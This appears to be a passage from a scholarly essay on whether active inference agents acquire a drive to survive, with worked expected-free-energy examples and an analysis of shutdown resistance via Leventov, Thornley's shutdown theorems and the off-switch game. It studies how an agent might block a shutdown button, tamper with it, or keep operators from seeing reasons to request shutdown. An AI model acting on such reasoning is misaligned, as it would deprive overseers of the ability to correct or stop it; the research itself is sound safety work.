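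In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese reply that it is too soon to declare enactivism and the free-energy principle incompatible, though they allow that the two have real conceptual differences. They think each supplies something the other lacks. Enactivism explains why things matter to an agent, and the free-energy principle offers mathematics for modelling an agent's autonomy, including in machines.

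This defends the principle as a modelling tool, but if the principle needs enactivism to explain why anything matters to an agent, then it doesn't explain by itself why continuing to exist should matter. A successful model of autonomy also need not be autonomous. For example, when $S$ falls to zero in a simulation of the toy cell, the laptop running it remains intact and can start the simulation again.

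### What would it be for software to cease to exist?

For an animal, the end of activity and the loss of the body usually happen close together, but for software they can happen separately. An operator can pause a program for a year, copy it to a thousand machines, or delete it and restore it from a backup. It isn't obvious which of these events a program with a drive to survive would try to avoid.

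The free-energy principle doesn't settle whether a machine can have a drive to survive, because the answer depends on which states one counts as part of the system. Suppose a program is paused by cutting the power. If one counts only the numbers in its memory, its surprisal is no higher than before, because it is frozen in a state it passed through while running. If one also counts the voltages in the processor, surprisal rises sharply, because the system is seldom in that state. The choice of which states to count is less arbitrary for an organism, because its body's activity maintains the boundary between it and its surroundings.

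An engineer who wanted to make a program aim to survive would also have to specify what should survive. If the aim is to keep this process running, the program has a reason to avoid even a short pause. If the aim is to preserve its stored parameters, a pause is harmless but deletion is bad. If any copy will do, deletion is acceptable as long as a backup exists. These aims have different consequences for whether the program would resist shutdown. If a language model avoids shutdown, it would also matter which of these aims, if any, its behaviour fits.

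Copying also makes it easy to supply the equally good replacement that removes a delivery robot's instrumental reason to guard its off switch.

### Computers that can't be copied

Some researchers want to build computers without this separation between a program and its hardware. Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Ordinary digital computers use a good deal of energy to make every chip behave identically, so that the same program and learned parameters work on any of them. Hinton proposed giving this up to save energy. A cheap analogue device could learn to use its own electrical quirks, including ones that nobody has measured. Its parameters would then be useless in any other device, and what it had learned would be lost when it broke, unless another device had first learned to imitate its outputs.

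In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Alexander Ororbia and Friston connect the idea to the free-energy principle. They describe mortal systems in terms of Markov blankets and how inference, learning and selection depend on one another. They hope the framework will guide the design of brain-like chips and of agents that incorporate living nerve tissue.

Hinton's mortality is different from Nave's precariousness, though. An analogue chip that can't be copied may still work perfectly after a year without power, if its parameters are held in stable materials. The chip's activity doesn't rebuild it, so it could be mortal in Hinton's sense and still be on the same side of Nave's line as the electricity control centre. Living nerve tissue would be on the other side, since it dies without nutrients.

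Mortality doesn't give a machine an aim either, because a mortal chip that sorts photographs has no more interest in lasting than a digital one. But if a machine has a goal, mortality strengthens its instrumental reason to survive. A delivery robot whose skills would be lost with its body can't rely on a replacement to deliver parcels equally well. Designers who adopted mortal computation to save energy might therefore make their machines harder to shut down, even without adding a survival instinct.

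In *Artificial consciousness: a perspective from the free energy principle* (2024), the philosopher Wanja Wiese argues that self-organising systems such as organisms share properties that artificial systems could have, but that standard computers lack even when they run the right program. One property concerns how causes produce their effects, which a standard computer doesn't reproduce even when it simulates the brain's equations. In a brain, one population of neurons can act directly on another. In a standard computer, the numbers that represent the two populations are stored in memory, and one affects the other only after the processor has fetched both and written back a result.

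Under the free-energy principle, the inferences that one can attribute to an organism also help to keep it in existence. A simulated organism may "eat" to keep a simulated energy level up, but the computer runs on mains electricity whatever that level is. The artificial agent with simulated needs that the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and colleagues are developing also raises the question of whether its inferences help to keep it in existence.

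Wiese's point still allows the principle to apply to every computer. A computer in its case is a physical thing with usual states, and can be described in the same way as a pebble. But it would be a mistake to confuse the program's inferences with those of the machine that runs it. Unlike Nave, Wiese leaves open the possibility that different hardware could close the gap.

### Purposes of one's own

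Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, distinguishes organisms from machines without relying on metabolism. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (*Mind & Language*, 2026), he accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that the purposes of current AI agents are imposed from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own, which arise together with their goal-directed behaviour.

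Shea applies this even to AI agents that pursue goals their designers didn't want. Suppose engineers train a robot to deliver parcels and it learns to collect them instead. Its behaviour still resulted from a target that people set. Misalignment therefore doesn't show that a machine has acquired purposes of its own.

Fourie (2025) reaches a similar view of AI systems, treating them as complex artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment. He explains their instrumental goals with Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. Similarly, a system may have to acquire resources and keep itself running if it is to pursue an imposed end for a long time. A machine can therefore have reason to preserve itself without having any purpose of its own, so Shea's conclusion is not grounds for assuming that AI systems won't resist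 shutdown.

Shea and Nave disagree most about the future. Shea writes that having one's own purposes doesn't require being biological, that AI systems could develop in that direction, and that there are "tiny hints of that already". He sees this as a choice, since people could instead keep AI systems as tools while making them more powerful. Nave thinks an artificial organism is close to impossible. People can build a machine one part at a time because each part stays intact until the next is added, but the parts of a cell break down unless all the others are already working. In the interview, she says the only way would be to start with a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells, and wait billions of years.

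That argument is about assembly, and it may not hold in every case. Freezing can pause living parts, as it does with the frozen embryos. Bioengineers can also start from existing cells, as Ororbia and Friston propose to do with nerve tissue, although Nave could fairly say that such an agent would have inherited its precariousness from an organism.

Nave also says that AI systems can't change their own objective functions and that only people change them. Developers usually do build AI systems this way, but it isn't obviously a limit of silicon, because a programmer can write a program that revises its own objective. Nave would presumably reply that the revisions still follow a higher rule that the program didn't make. But organisms don't choose the laws of chemistry either, so this reply depends on her further claim that no fixed list of possibilities covers what an organism may become.

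The neuroscientist Anil Seth also emphasises self-maintenance. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth 2026) is mainly about consciousness, but part of its case rests on the fact that even a single neuron constantly regenerates the materials it is made of. Seth argues that one can't separate what a brain does from what it is, in the way one can separate a program from a computer. This agrees with Nave about the difference between organisms and present-day machines. Seth also describes how shutdown could become difficult even if the machine had no drive to survive. If people came to believe that AI systems were conscious and gave them rights, they might be unable to turn the systems off even when the systems acted against human interests.

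### Which premise has to go?

Four claims in this dispute are each plausible but can't all be true: the free-energy principle applies to anything that keeps to its usual states; whatever the principle applies to has a drive to persist; a pendulum keeps to its usual states; and a pendulum has no drive to persist.

Nobody disputes that pendulums keep to their usual states, so anyone who wants the principle alone to explain the drive to survive has to accept that pendulums have one too. Nave calls this position "mathematically-motivated animism". The alternative she offers is instrumentalism, on which talk of drives is only a convenient way of describing complicated systems. That removes the conflict, but it implies that an animal's drive to survive is no more real than a pendulum's. Van Es and Kirchhoff keep the difference between organisms and pebbles and add a requirement of autonomy, so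 they have to give up the claim that being covered by the principle is enough for a drive. This option gives up the least, and they can keep the rest of their theory.

Nave gives up the same claim, but her case against machines assumes that a machine's parts last without the machine's activity. This is true of the grid's control centre and of the computers that run today's AI. If engineers built a robot out of parts that decayed and rebuilt one another, she would have to accept that it had a goal of existing or say that constraint closure wasn't sufficient. Shea has to explain when a purpose that began with a designer or a training process becomes the agent's own, since organisms didn't choose the purposes that evolution gave them either.

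Those who think that ordinary software could have a drive to survive must deny that a drive requires a need. On their view, a system has such a drive if it represents its own continuation and acts to secure it, even if a year without power would not harm it. Altman's formula for intrinsic self-preservation already fits this view, since a programmer can define its term "alive" and write the formula into an agent made entirely of stable parts. Nave could still argue that the goal belonged to the programmer, but the agent would resist being switched off either way.

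## Where can self-preservation enter an active inference agent's objective?

Unlike Altman's formula for intrinsic self-preservation, an active inference agent's objective has no term for being alive. An engineer can write down the whole objective without deciding whether the agent should persist. Survival can still enter through the agent's preferences, its curiosity, how far ahead it plans, and how its model represents being off.

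### How the agent scores a plan

Take a satellite that plans its own manoeuvres. For each plan $\pi$, its generative model predicts how likely each hidden state $s$ and each observation $o$ would be, written $Q(s\mid\pi)$ and $Q(o\mid\pi)$. The satellite also has prior preferences $P(o)$, a distribution over observations that its plans should bring about. The expected free energy of a plan is then

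$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{expected cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

The expected cost is the average surprisal of the predicted observations, measured against the preferences. The information gain is how far, on average, the observations would shift the satellite's beliefs about the hidden state. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same divergence between two distributions used in the variational free energy. Lower scores are better, and information gain lowers a plan's score.

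The same quantity has a second common form:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\Big[H\big[P(o\mid s)\big]\Big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how far the predicted observations diverge from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty $H$ about what the satellite would observe even if it knew the true state, as with a fogged camera.

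Preferences enter both forms only through $P(o)$, the preferred probability of each outcome. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) treats $\ln P(o)$ as the outcome's utility, so an outcome with one more nat of utility has about 2.7 times the preferred probability.

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

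The number $\gamma$ sets how reliably the agent picks the plan with the lowest score. Many implementations also take account of how well each plan fits the observations so far. The agents in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) then add up the probabilities of all the plans that share the same next action, and take the action with the highest total.

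### An agent that seeks its own end

Operators sometimes bring a satellite down at the end of its mission so that it burns up instead of becoming debris. Suppose our satellite can end up only intact or destroyed, and its observations always show which has occurred, so there is no ambiguity. It has a 95% chance of remaining intact if it stays up and a 5% chance if it comes down.

If the preferred probability of being intact is 0.9, the risk of staying up is $0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.9} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.1}$, or about 0.02. The table gives the scores for this and two other sets of preferences, with $\gamma = 1$.

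| Preferred probability of being intact | $G$ of staying up | $G$ of coming down | Chance that it chooses to come down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 88% |

Only the preferences differ between the rows. With $\gamma = 4$, the satellite in the bottom row would choose to destroy itself more than 99.9% of the time, even though it uses the same equations as the satellite in the top row and plans just as well.

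The top row is also a weaker commitment to survival than it appears. A plan certain to keep the satellite intact would have a risk of 0.11, while a plan with a one in ten chance of destroying it would match the preferences exactly and have a risk of zero. In the first formula, the safe plan makes preferred outcomes more likely but leaves the satellite nothing to learn. Designers can make this effect negligible with steeper preferences. Sajid and colleagues, for example, gave one agent utilities of 4 and −4 nats for success and failure, which makes success about 3,000 times more probable under its preferences.

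### Preferences written as set points

The most direct way to put survival into the objective is to have the agent prefer the conditions that keep it going, such as a charged battery. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) attributes the "survival instinct" of active inference agents to such preferences, since the agents avoid departures from their set points, which score high in free energy. But set points protect an agent only against dangers that would disturb the quantities they cover. For example, erasing a robot's memory leaves its battery full, so a preference for a full battery gives the robot no reason to avoid the erasure.

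Even an agent with a simulated body may have no preference about being alive. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a forager on a six-by-six grid that dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen level crosses a lethal limit. It observes its position, the resource on its square and a noisy reading of each need, but none of these observations represents death. It prefers food and water, and in one version these preferences strengthen as its estimates of its hunger and thirst rise. It never has a preference about oxygen, which recovers by itself on land. When the agent survives, it does so because its designers chose preferences that help keep it alive.

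Designers can also write preferences that change over time. Torresan and colleagues note that designers generally have to specify an agent's preferences in advance, because most active inference agents can't learn what they should do. They gave some agents on a three-by-three grid a different target for each step of the route to a goal. A satellite's designers could use the same method to make it prefer being intact until its mission ends and destroyed afterwards.

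### Preferences taken from the agent's own model

Kiefer writes that a separately specified preference distribution "is not a deep feature of active inference". The agent's own generative model, averaged over its actions, can be used instead. The agent then prefers whatever it expects to happen when it behaves as it usually does.

Defining an agent's preferences as whatever is typical of it has the largest consequences for designers. If the agent has usually been running, this definition gives it a preference for running. Designers can't delete that preference as a separate entry, because changing what the agent prefers means changing what it predicts. When they write the preferences by hand, they can leave survival out, and anyone can check the numbers.

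The fullest argument for identifying preferences with the model comes from Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They start from a physical description of an agent and its environment and make three assumptions:

- The agent and the environment evolve together as a random process.
- The agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of its environment fixes everything it observes and does.
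- The possible histories of the whole system can be counted, which is a technical convenience.

From these they derive the probability that an agent with history $h$ will take a course of action $a$:

$$-\ln P(a\mid h) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s\mid a,h)\,\|\,P(s\mid h)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(s\mid a,h)}\Big[H\big[P(o\mid s,h)\big]\Big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $s$ and $o$ stand for whole paths of external states and observations. The agent is most likely to do whatever has the least risk and ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues interpret $P(s\mid h)$, the distribution of external paths before we know what the agent will do, as the agent's preferences.

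The equation neither assumes nor implies survival. Suppose that a satellite with a given history comes down 90% of the time. Its surroundings, described in enough detail, show which course it took, so paths on which it comes down make up 90% of the "preferred" distribution. The risk of coming down is then $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.11, and the risk of staying up is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30. Ambiguity is zero because the surroundings also determine the observations. Converting the risks back into probabilities gives the original 90% and 10%. A satellite that stays up 90% of the time satisfies the equation equally well, and in both cases the most "preferred" outcome is the one that usually happens.

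We can estimate those frequencies for an existing system by watching it. For a system that has not been built, the designer is still deciding what the frequencies should be, so the preferences have to come from somewhere else. Da Costa and colleagues accept that designers may specify the preferences separately, provided that the two models agree on the parts they share. They do this in their own simulation, where an agent moves through a T-shaped maze in which one arm pays \$1,000 and the other costs \$1,000. They write the agent's preferences by hand, for the gain and against the loss. The agent first visits the bottom of the maze for a cue that shows which arm pays, then collects the money. It has preferences about money but none about lasting beyond the task's two moves.

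Survival can enter the objective unnoticed in a more realistic way when an agent learns its preferences. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), agents learn from experience which outcomes and states to prefer. Suppose a satellite starts with one imaginary observation of "running" and one of "off", then adds each real hourly observation to the count. After 98 hours, its preferred probability of running is 99%, and being off has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. The satellite never counts an hour of being off because it can't observe anything then. As with the springs that happened to last, the records come only from survivors. If the satellite checked a clock whenever it restarted and counted the missing hours, its preferences would come to include regular shutdowns.

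In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences and the model's predictions are different distributions, and that researchers have confused them partly because they write both as $P(o)$. Some earlier work equated the two. Parr and Friston (2019) compared the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs.

Champion and colleagues also consider an agent that reasons about preferred outcomes with the same rules it ordinarily uses to predict observations from states and to infer states from observations. They prove that its preferences over states must then equal its prior beliefs about states, so an agent that expected to be damaged would prefer to be damaged. They allow that preferences and predictions may coincide for a system at a steady state, but an agent is not always at a steady state.

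Kiefer is right that the theory permits the identification, but Champion and colleagues describe engineering practice better. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues relate preferences to the "characteristic outcomes" of open systems, which is the reading closest to the free-energy principle, but they add that programmers usually hard code the preferences. So for most current agents, the designer chooses whether the agent prefers to survive. This could change if more designers let agents learn their preferences from records of their own operation.

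### Does the choice of formula matter?

Champion and colleagues compare four formulas for expected free energy. The first two are the forms given above, which are equal. The third replaces risk over observations with risk over states, which compares the states the agent predicts with the states it prefers. The fourth rearranges the third into an energy term and an entropy term. If the agent uses the same rule to link states to observations throughout, the last two formulas never give lower scores than the first two.

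They find that both possible definitions have a drawback. The one that uses risk over states has a published justification, but only two of the four formulas follow from it. All four follow from the one that uses risk over observations, but nobody has yet derived that definition from first principles.

The choice between these versions doesn't decide whether an agent has a survival drive, because every version compares a forecast with a target, and survival matters only if the target includes it. But the choice can affect what the agent protects. Suppose a robot with a failing battery can jam its gauge at "full". If it prefers "full" readings with probability 0.99, jamming the gauge has a risk of 0.01, which is nearly perfect. If it instead prefers a full battery with the same probability, and expects the battery to go flat, the same plan has a risk of 4.6. A robot that prefers "full" readings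 may therefore let its battery run down while the gauge still reads "full".

The formulas also limit which preferences a designer can combine. Suppose a status light shows green 60% of the time when a machine is healthy and 40% of the time when it is damaged. A designer might want the machine to prefer green with probability 0.8 and to have matching preferences about its health. No matching health preferences exist, because even a permanently healthy machine shows green only 60% of the time. Champion and colleagues work through these numbers and get "probabilities" of 2 for healthy and −1 for damaged.

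### What an agent would miss by being off

Curiosity can give an active inference agent a reason to stay on, depending on its model, because an agent that is off learns nothing. Suppose a satellite's model has nine states. Eight are working states, and it can't predict which of them it will be in, while the ninth is "destroyed". Its preferences are flat, so every state has the same surprisal under them, $\ln 9$. If it stays up, it expects to learn which working state it is in, an expected information gain of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats, whereas it would learn nothing if destroyed. With $\gamma = 1$, it therefore chooses to stay up with probability 8/9, even though it has no preference for survival.

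Suppose the model instead distinguishes eighty places where the wreckage might land. With flat preferences over all 88 states, the satellite chooses destruction ten times out of eleven. The formula credits it with learning where the wreckage fell, although it will no longer exist by then. Kiefer raises a related objection to maximum-occupancy agents, which seek the greatest variety of future actions and states. Their designers represent death as a single state that the agent cannot leave. In a more realistic model, a body that falls apart can end up in far more arrangements than a living one, so death should attract such agents.

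Curiosity also fades as an agent learns its environment. Sajid and colleagues put an agent without preferences on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares, with a goal on one square and a hole in another. Finding either reveals where the other is, so the agent fell into the hole about as often as it reached the goal. It averaged 50 out of 100, while an agent with preferences scored almost 100. Falling in was less final than death, because the agent kept its beliefs from one episode to the next. But once it knew the lake, it had almost nothing left to learn, and Sajid and colleagues expect such an agent's behaviour to lose its purpose over time.

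A designer who wants an agent to be indifferent to its own destruction might give "intact" and "destroyed" equal preferred probabilities. This isn't quite neutral, because certain survival and certain destruction would each have a risk of 0.69, while a plan with a 50% chance of each would have a risk of zero. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) offers the better option of specifying no preference over that variable. The framework treats this as "liking whatever we predict will happen", so the variable adds no risk to any plan.

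### How far ahead the agent looks

Survival can also matter to an agent as a means, if its plans reach far enough into the future. The agent adds up the expected free energy of each step up to its planning horizon. Suppose a satellite's only preference is to take a photograph each hour, with probability 0.9, so an hour with a photograph adds 0.11 nats to the total and an hour without one adds 2.30. Debris is approaching. Dodging it would take three hours, during which the satellite couldn't take photographs, while a collision would end its photography permanently.

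If the satellite plans three hours ahead, dodging and not dodging both carry a penalty of 6.9 nats, so it has no reason to dodge. If it plans 24 hours ahead, the total penalty is 9.1 nats for dodging and 55.3 for the collision, so it protects itself even though its preferences concern only photographs. In Grimbly and colleagues' foraging task, where hunger worsens by one level per step, an agent that plans three steps ahead can foresee starvation only when it is three or fewer levels away.

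This result depends on the model including the hours without photographs after the collision. If the calculation stops at the collision, the collision adds only the 2.3 nats of its first hour and becomes the better plan. Risk and ambiguity are never negative, so under the second formula a plan that ends early avoids any further increase in its total. Designers can prevent this by giving every plan the same length and representing "off" as a state that lasts. Otherwise they may build an agent that seeks its own destruction even though they gave it no preference for being destroyed.

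An agent doesn't always need to plan far ahead for survival to matter as a means to its goal. In Friston and colleagues' inductive planning method, the designer specifies an intended end state, and the agent works backwards from it to find which states can still lead there. The agent then heavily penalises moves into states that can't. In one illustration, the agent can reach a goal twelve moves away while planning only a few moves ahead.

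If an agent's model represents destruction as a state with no way out, the agent can't reach any other intended state from there. An agent that plans toward intended states with such a model will avoid being destroyed for the sake of almost any goal it hasn't yet reached, unless the model includes a replacement that could reach the goal instead.

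## Would an active inference agent resist being switched off?

An active inference agent will resist being switched off if the plans that keep it on have a lower expected free energy than the plan of allowing the shutdown. Designers can write preferences that favour either, so the answer seems to depend on their choices. Roman Leventov, however, argued in 2022 that the theory itself implies resistance.

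### Leventov's argument

Under active inference, an agent minimises expected free energy, but the theory doesn't fix the period over which to add it up. Leventov takes the natural period to be the agent's whole life, which for an AI system may have no set end. The total over an endless future is infinite, so the agent can't simply minimise it. It can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. In the strongest form of the argument, this gives the agent a reason to gather knowledge and resources, avoid interference and keep running. AI safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to share these aims, an idea called instrumental convergence. Leventov concludes that minimising expected free energy and instrumental convergence are the same thing.

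He adds that people hold a deep belief that they are free-energy-minimising agents, and that this belief works as a preference about what kind of thing to be. An AI system with the same belief might sometimes put it ahead of the preferences its designers had added for alignment. Leaving the belief out of the code might not help, since a sufficiently intelligent system could form it by reading about active inference.

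Leventov later distinguished active inference as an architecture, meaning a set of parts from which engineers build a system, from active inference as a theory of what any agent is. He equates the theory with instrumental convergence, so in his view using a different architecture would not avoid the problem. Da Costa and colleagues give this some support, because they find that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences. But a reinforcement learning agent that lets itself be switched off would fit the theory as well as one that resists.

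The open-ended future supports the argument less than it seems to, because a long horizon magnifies an agent's preference but doesn't determine whether the agent prefers to be on or off. Suppose an agent prefers "on" to "off" in each hour with probability 0.6. An hour off is then worse than an hour on by 0.41 nats, and a day off is worse than a day on by 9.7 nats, which makes the agent about 17,000 times more likely to choose the day on. If it instead prefers "off" with probability 0.6, it is about 17,000 times more likely to choose the day off.

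An endless planning horizon can even reverse the conclusion. If the agent counts expected free energy only until it shuts down, as in the example of the satellite's collision, a plan that adds a steady amount every hour forever has an infinite total, while a plan that ends in shutdown has a finite one. The agent would then choose to shut down as soon as it could.

The identity belief does not necessarily make an agent resist shutdown. An agent that reads the literature and concludes that it minimises free energy changes its predictions about itself, but not its preferences if its designers specified those separately. The belief is also compatible with accepting shutdown, because a free-energy minimiser should do so when that plan has the lowest expected free energy. Leventov himself was unsure whether the belief had any non-trivial content.

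An active inference agent may resist being switched off if it has a preference for *being a running* free-energy minimiser. Suppose its preferences assign probability 0.9 to being one and, separately, 0.99 to doing what its operator asks. When the operator asks it to shut down, it can satisfy only one of the two. With $\gamma = 1$, it complies 92% of the time. If the first preference is raised to 0.999, it refuses 91% of the time. So Leventov is right that a preference about identity could outweigh an alignment goal, but a person or training process has to give the agent that preference and make it strong.

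### Allowing or blocking a shutdown

The simplest case has two options. The agent can allow the shutdown, which certainly leaves it off, or block it, which certainly leaves it on. Nothing is ambiguous, so each option scores the surprisal of its outcome under the agent's preferences. If $p$ is the preferred probability of "on", the softmax gives

$$P(\text{block}) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

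With $\gamma = 1$, the agent blocks the switch with the same probability that its preferences assign to "on", whether that is 0.99, 0.5 (indifference) or 0.01. A higher $\gamma$ exaggerates any leaning. At $\gamma = 16$, an agent with a mild preference of 0.6 for staying on blocks the switch 99.8% of the time. An indifferent agent still blocks it half the time at any $\gamma$, which makes the switch too unreliable for an operator to depend on.

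In the next case, the agent is still indifferent between "on" and "off", but it also has a display it can learn from. If it stays on, the display will show the answer to a question, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. If it goes off, the display will be blank. The agent has no preference among "yes", "no" and the blank. Staying on brings an expected information gain of $\ln 2$, or 0.7 nats, and going off brings none. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent therefore blocks with probability 2/3, even though it has no preference for staying on and no goal that staying on would serve.

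The effect grows with the number of open questions. With $N$ equally likely and equally preferred answers, the agent blocks with probability $N/(N+1)$. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the agent blocks 99.9% of the time. Designers can cancel the effect by making the agent prefer the blank more strongly. For one yes-or-no question, they would give the blank a preferred probability of 1/2 and each answer 1/4. But the correction has to match what the agent still has to learn, so it must change as the agent learns.

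*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) mentions experiments in which curiosity-driven agents learned to avoid dying in video games. Death only sent them back to the beginning, but they avoided it because the beginning had become too familiar to be interesting.

### Agents that press the button themselves

If designers give the agent a strong preference for "off", it may not wait for its operator to switch it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) studies an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it.

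Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. Preventing the press lowers the chance to 10%, and causing it raises the chance to 90%. With $\gamma = 1$ and no other preferences, an active inference agent behaves as follows.

| Preferred probability of "on" | Prevents | Leaves alone | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 42% | 29% |
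| 0.01 | 2% | 18% | 80% |

The agent in the bottom row is as much of a nuisance as the one in the top row, because it keeps switching itself off when people want it to work.

Thornley's First Theorem generalizes this pattern. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause that. Active inference agents with fixed preferences meet only some of these conditions.

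| Thornley's condition | In plain words | Does an active inference agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Yes |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose next and plans accordingly | In some designs |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about results, and not about whether it tampered with the button | Yes, unless designers add a preference about tampering |
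| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | No |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | Yes |
| Better Chances | It always wants a higher probability of the outcome it prefers | No |

Many active inference agents compare fixed sequences of actions, so they don't work out what they would choose after seeing the next outcome. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that do this by searching a tree of future actions and observations.

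Both failures come from how the agent treats risk. An agent can prefer "on" to "off" and still prefer a small chance of "off" to none, just as the satellite scored a one in ten chance of destruction better than certain safety. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes a less preferred action, but a softmax agent sometimes does.

So the First Theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the table of choices shows the same behaviour in any agent with a strong preference, and at $\gamma = 16$ the 80% figures become practically 100%. The failures also create a new problem for the agent that seems neutral. At $\gamma = 16$, the agent in the middle row leaves the button alone 99% of the time. But if it learns that the operator is 90% likely to press, and that tampering would lower this to 50%, it tampers more than 99% of the time. It seemed neutral only because the operator's chance of pressing already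 matched the 50% it prefers.

The Second Theorem shows why real neutrality about shutdown is hard to arrange. It assumes Completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Thornley imagines an agent built to discover facts, which can have a short life or a long one and discovers between zero and five facts in either. If it prefers more facts to fewer within each length of life, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. In the rest, it has a reason to change the time of its shutdown. An active inference agent satisfies Completeness because it gives every plan a single number.

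The satellite that prefers to take a photograph every hour is hard to make neutral about being switched off. Its designers might try giving it no preference about photographs while it is off. An hour off then adds nothing to its total, whereas an hour on adds 0.11 nats even when it gets its photograph. Over 24 hours, the total for shutdown is 2.5 nats lower, so the satellite, given the choice, turns itself off 93% of the time. To remove the bias, the designers would have to make an hour off add exactly 0.11 nats too, and change that figure whenever the chance of a good photograph changed.

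The Third Theorem concerns patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. An active inference agent's patience depends mostly on how far ahead it plans. A shorter horizon makes it less willing to make sacrifices to survive, but also less useful, as with the satellite that doesn't plan far enough ahead to avoid the debris.

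### When the operator asks

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to, because its preferences depend on whether its owner objects. An artificial agent's preferences could likewise depend on whether someone has asked it to shut down. A request is also evidence, since people who urgently ask a machine to stop probably know of some harm it has missed.

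Active inference can represent both ideas. Designers can write preferences for pairs of observations, so that the agent prefers "off" when it has received a request to shut down and "on" when it hasn't. Such an agent obeys the requests it receives. But if it also wants photographs, it does better when no request arrives, so it has a reason to keep its operator from seeing anything that might prompt one.

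*The Veto Variable* discusses the off-switch game, a formal model of the idea that a request is evidence. In the game, an agent that is unsure what its human wants has a reason to leave the switch working, because the human's decision is evidence about whether to continue. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 90% chance of doing one unit of good and a 10% chance of doing one unit of harm. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8. Letting a human veto the plan raises that to 0.85 if the human judges correctly 95% of the time, but lowers it to 0.75 if the human is right 85% of the time. A confident agent therefore defers only to people who are more reliable than its own estimate.

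The game's inventors also noted that an agent with other ways of finding out what people want might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. An active inference agent has an extra reason to do that, because it values learning for its own sake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result assumes an agent that is already trying to do what the human wants. An active inference agent would need that aim among its preferences, because uncertainty about the world doesn't supply it.

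### Is this just instrumental convergence?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, without appealing to the free-energy principle, that a machine with almost any goals would try to survive, keep those goals and acquire resources, because each of these would help it achieve its goals. If an active inference agent protects itself only to achieve some other goal, such as taking photographs, self-evidencing adds nothing to Omohundro's argument.

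That argument is weaker than it sounds. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and they might fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what would help an agent reach its goals and what it will pursue.

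Gallow found that an ideally rational agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards options that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and lead to more choices later. He also found that random desires don't make the agent more likely than not to choose survival.

Gallow has a counterexample to reading the last of these as a preference for survival. An agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying, and it faces the same choice again after each round it survives. If there are at most ten rounds, it has eleven plans, depending on how many rounds it is willing to play, and only one of them is to play none. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the eleven will usually pull the trigger at least once, even though someone who plays all ten rounds has only a 16% chance of surviving.

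Gallow's odds assume random desires, so they don't carry over to active inference agents, whose designers choose their preferences. Every such agent also has curiosity, which in the off-switch calculation favoured staying on without serving any further goal. This is the clearest addition that active inference makes to Omohundro's argument, but it comes from the information-gain term in an engineer's formula. The effect lasts only while the agent has something left to learn, and only if its model implies that it would learn nothing while off.

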